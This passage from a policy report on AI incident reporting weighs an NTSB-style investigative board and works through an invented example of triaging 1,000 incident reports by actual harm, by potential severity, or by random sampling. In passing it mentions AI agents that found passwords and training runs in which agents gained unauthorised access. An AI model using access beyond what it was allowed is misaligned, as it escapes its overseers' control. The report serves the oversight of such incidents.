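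Several proposals would give follow-up to an independent body. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) calls for a board to find the root causes of significant incidents. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the Hugging Face break-in to argue for stronger information-sharing requirements. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that by September Arnold and Llerena wanted a federal investigator modelled on the NTSB, with the power to compel documents and testimony. Under their proposal, investigations would open only on clear triggers and stay confined to the incident. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that several do not investigate at once.

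An independent board could examine decisions by regulators as well as developers, as the NTSB did when it criticised the FAA after Flight 514. But boards are slow and can investigate only a few cases. Dixon and Frase wrote about "significant" incidents, and Arnold and Llerena about "serious" ones. Either word could exclude near misses if it refers to the harm done. GovAI avoids this by explicitly including near misses.

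Only a week passed between OpenAI's outage on 4 July and the Hugging Face break-in. A board could hardly have reported by then, and an official working to the usual deadlines might not have read the incident report in time. Requiring OpenAI to find the cause could have helped only if it had to do so before restarting, as the federal guidance recommends. A law could require both a short inquiry by the developer before a restart and a longer one by outsiders afterwards, since the two would serve different purposes.

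### Choosing among 1,000 reports

Every version of the duty needs a rule for deciding which reports get a full investigation. Suppose an office receives 1,000 reports a year and has 1,000 staff-days for follow-up (all figures in this example are invented). A full investigation takes 20 staff-days, so the office can carry out 50. Eighty of the reports describe events that did some harm, and 920 describe near misses. Forty of the events, 8 harmful ones and 32 near misses, have a cause that could one day lead to a disaster, but nobody knows in advance which forty.

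If the office triages by actual harm, it investigates the 50 most harmful events. Assuming that the amount of harm does not indicate how dangerous the underlying cause is, the office will find 5 of the 8 dangerous causes among the harmful events and none of the 32 among the near misses.

If it triages by potential severity, staff rate what each event could plausibly have led to and investigate the 50 with the highest ratings. The ratings are imperfect because staff work from short reports and lack the kind of data used in the nuclear industry's precursor analyses. Suppose 24 of the 50 prove to have a dangerous cause. The other 16 dangerous causes are then among the 950 lower-rated reports.

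The office could also set aside some time for a random sample of those 950 low-rated reports. For example, it could fully investigate 43 highly rated events and have reviewers spend one day on the logs for each of 100 low-rated reports. That would leave 40 days for full investigations of two events found through the reviews.

| Rule | Full investigations | Short reviews | Dangerous causes found | Dangerous causes missed |
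|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | 50 | None | 5 | 35 |
| Potential severity | 50 | None | 24 | 16 |
| Potential severity with a random sample | 45 | 100 | About 22 | About 18 |

An office finds almost five times as many dangerous causes when it triages by potential severity rather than by actual harm. But this may leave people who suffered real harm without an explanation, so the office might reserve some investigations for them.

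The random sample seems to make things slightly worse by taking time away from reports that are more likely to matter, but it shows the office what its ratings miss. It has about an 83% chance of containing at least one of the 16 hidden causes, if a day with the logs is enough to recognise it. If reviewers find two in 100, the office can estimate about 19 among the 950. With only one year of data, the true number could be anything from 2 to more than 60. Five years at the same rate would narrow the range to about 9 to 35.

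The office can then use what it learns to improve its ratings. If both events involved agents that had found passwords, staff can rate such reports higher in future. If that brings 30 of the 40 dangerous causes into the top 50, the office would find about 27 a year even with the sample, compared with 24 before. The reviewers should not know how staff rated an event, because a low rating may reassure them as well. Sampling also discourages companies from playing down what happened, because a report that looks harmless still has about a one in ten chance of a closer look.

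Random sampling would be far less effective at finding unreported near misses. Anthropic's July search found six runs with unauthorised access among 141,006. An inspector who drew 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six, so finding unreported near misses requires automated monitoring or a targeted search of the logs.
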